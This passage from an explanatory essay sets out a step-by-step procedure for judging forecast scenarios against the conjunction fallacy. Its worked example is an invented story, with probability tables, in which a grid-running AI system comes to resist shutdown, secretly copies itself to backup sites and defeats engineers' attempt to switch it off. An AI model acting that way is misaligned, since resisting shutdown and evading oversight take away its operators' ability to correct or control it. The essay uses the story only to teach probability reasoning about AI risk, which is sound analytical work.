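By the last round, eight of the 20 students who could see their estimates made almost no conjunction errors, while six made them nearly every time. Many students seem to have averaged the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one. With chances of 25% and 85%, a weighted average like this gives 37%, but the correct answer is 21%. The mistake would be much larger in a long story. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance, the probability that all of them happen is 33%, but any average of them is 80%.

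Some people still made the error on a short problem even with the most successful of these methods. No experiment appears to have tested any of the methods on a forecast with many steps.

### A procedure for judging a story

These findings suggest a way to judge a scenario:

1. Before reading the story, write down the probability of its plain outcome.
2. List the steps that must happen for the story to come true.
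3. Estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Multiply the estimates.
5. Compare the result with the estimate from step 1.
6. When new evidence arrives, record separately how far it moves the story and the outcome.

Suppose the plain outcome is that, by the end of 2035, an AI system runs some country's electricity grid and the operators cannot switch it off. A reader imagines 10,000 possible futures and guesses that this happens in 20 of them, or 0.2%. The reader then opens this invented story:

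*After a winter of blackouts, a national grid operator lets an AI system run the grid without human approval. The system does so well that the operator dismisses most of the engineers who could run the grid by hand. The system's training has rewarded it for avoiding interruptions, and it comes to treat its own shutdown as one. It secretly copies itself to backup sites. In 2034, the remaining engineers try to shut it down and fail.*

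| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Futures left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts lead an operator to hand over control | 30% | 3,000 |
| The operator dismisses most of the engineers | 50% | 1,500 |
| The system comes to resist being shut down | 20% | 300 |
| It copies itself without anyone noticing | 30% | 90 |
| The engineers try to shut it down and fail | 40% | 36 |

The story now has a probability of 36 in 10,000, while its outcome has a probability of only 20 in 10,000. This breaks the conjunction rule, so either the reader has overestimated the probability of some of the steps, or the original guess for the outcome was too low.

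Suppose the reader decides, after reading the story, that the original guess overlooked how dependent an operator might become on the system. The reader keeps the 36 and looks for other routes. Much the same events might follow a handover made to save money (24 futures), or a foreign state might seize the grid with its own AI (25). The reader adds 15 for routes that nobody has thought of. In 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick recommended including such an allowance in risk assessments, as Derbyshire and colleagues note. The new total is 100 in 10,000, or 1%.

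If the first guess had been 500 instead of 20, the story's 36 would not have contradicted it. The reader would have had to ask whether other routes could plausibly account for the remaining 464.

Suppose the reader gets one of two pieces of news, neither of which affects anything else in the example. In the first, an operator really does hand over its grid after blackouts, so the story's first step becomes certain. In the second, tests show that AI systems are twice as likely to resist being shut down as the reader had thought, which doubles the probability of both the story and the similar route that begins with saving money.

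| | Story, per 10,000 | Outcome, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 36 | 100 |
| An operator hands over its grid after blackouts | 120 | 184 |
| Tests show more resistance to shutdown | 72 | 160 |

The handover more than triples the story's probability but less than doubles the outcome's. The test results have less effect on the story's probability, but they add 60 futures in which the outcome occurs, most of them by the story's route. A reader who tracked only one of these probabilities would miss these differences.

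### How much of the procedure has been tested?

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Estimate the outcome first | Some: in one experiment, people made the error only when they judged the conjunction first |
| List the steps | Indirect: people make fewer errors when they can see how the claims are related |
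| Estimate each step given the earlier ones | None for long stories |
| Multiply the estimates | Some: people overestimated less when they could see their own numbers, but only with two draws |
| Compare the story with the outcome | Indirect: discussing two statements side by side reduced errors |
| Record the effect of evidence separately | Indirect: people can learn to update probabilities, but keeping two records is untested |

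*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes evidence for the last step, a training experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer in which almost nobody could update probabilities correctly at first. Accuracy rose to about 60% among people who learned to use Bayes' theorem and to 75–90% among those who learned to express the problem as frequencies. Five weeks later, the first group's accuracy had fallen to about 20%, while the second group remained accurate. This supports counting futures, as in the grid example, though people in the experiment were given the numbers they needed, and a reader of an AI scenario has to guess them.

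Writing the multiplication down prevents arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the estimates, which compound over a long chain. The third step is therefore the weakest part of the procedure. A reader who has just followed a convincing story may find each event natural and overestimate its probability. One untested remedy is to have someone who has not read the story estimate the probability of each event from a plain list.
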